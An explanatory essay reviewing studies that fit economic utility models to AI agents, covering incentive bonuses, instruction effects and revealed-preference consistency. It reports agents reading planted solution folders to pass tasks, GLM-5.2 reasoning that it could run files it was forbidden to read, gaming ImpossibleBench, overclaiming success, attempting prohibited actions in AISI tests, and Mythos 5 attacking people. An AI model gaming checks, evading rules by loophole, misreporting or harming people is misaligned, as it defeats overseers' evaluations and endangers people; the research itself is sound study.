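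Su raised the success rate on scheduling from 60% to 100% by giving valuable tasks a stronger model, a larger thinking budget, and a second attempt if the first failed. This cost 4.8 times as much, and the value produced per unit of cost fell from 6.6 to 1.6. Su counts such resources as an incentive, but agents didn't earn them in this experiment, because each task's value determined its model and budget. The result therefore shows that better-equipped agents succeed more often, but not that agents respond to the prospect of better equipment.

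The agents in Su's simulation do respond to bonuses, but only because the simulation assumes they do. Its comparison between schemes is also flawed, because Su gives the agents intrinsic motivation under the full scheme but not under the alternatives. That motivation alone would produce an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than half of the full scheme's average of 0.56. So the simulation can't show that the full scheme creates effort.

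The simulated agents also made false claims more often than the real ones. Under the simplest scheme, a third of the simulated agents' claims were false, while the real models made false claims in at most 1.7% of runs. Su points out that the real tasks were short and had outside checks, and that agents might overclaim more in longer tasks where they control the reporting.

Instructions have a much clearer effect than promises. Roth and colleagues repeated their planted-folder test with five versions of the prompt. Without any warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the folder in 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to use solution or test files reduced it to zero. The general request also reduced the rate for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from 44.9% to 25%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased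 from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request, though with one run per task this could be chance. Gemini still used the folder in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt explicitly banned reading it.

The rates without a warning probably overstate the misconduct. A note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid using them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it.

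None of these sentences changed the score an agent could earn. An agent that cared only about its score would have ignored them unless it expected a penalty. The AI systems seem to have learned to follow instructions, and the basic model has no term for this. Beta doesn't fit because no reward depends on following the instructions, and gamma doesn't quite fit because an agent can obey a rule without caring about its purpose. For example, in one run GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the files, and it noted in its reasoning that nobody had forbidden running them.

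A developer who wants to stop a known form of gaming should therefore forbid it before designing a bonus. A prohibition is less useful against gaming that nobody has foreseen, which only the general request addresses. It also doesn't always work, since the models in AISI's cybersecurity tests attempted things that the rules prohibited.

### Are the choices consistent?

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference is economists' standard test of whether a utility function can describe someone's choices. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to spend on checking its program. Correctness checks cost 1 each and security checks cost 2, and the agent buys two correctness checks and four security checks. Then the prices swap, and it buys four correctness checks and two security checks. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for 8 but didn't. The first purchase implies that it prefers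 the first combination to the second, and the second purchase implies the reverse. No utility function that favours more checks over fewer can fit both purchases.

Wang and Huang propose applying this test to how an agent divides its tokens as budgets and prices change, but they don't run it.

Chen and colleagues, whose study Bergemann and colleagues cite, found that GPT-3.5 divided budgets more consistently than human subjects, but its consistency depended on how the choices were worded. Mazeika and colleagues found greater consistency in larger models, which is the best evidence that the utility model is becoming more accurate. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express can be highly unstable when the format of the question changes.

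These studies asked models to choose between described options. Results from agents carrying out tasks are less consistent. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but gamed ImpossibleBench least often. If each model had one fixed gamma, and the benchmarks differed only in how tempting they were, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each benchmark.

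Models' statements about their conduct are also a poor guide to it. When AISI asked models about rule-breaking they had attempted, the models described it as wrong less than half of the time. In a starker case, Mythos 5 attacked people it said would be harmed, acting against its own stated judgement. A utility function used in oversight should be fitted to models' actions rather than their statements, because only the actions affect the principal.

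For current systems, it is safer to treat gamma as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and to measure it again when the task changes. Making the utility function depend on context can always restore consistency, because the agent can then value cheating differently in a suspected test than in ordinary work. But the function then needs a new value for every new context, and that value is what the developer wanted to predict.
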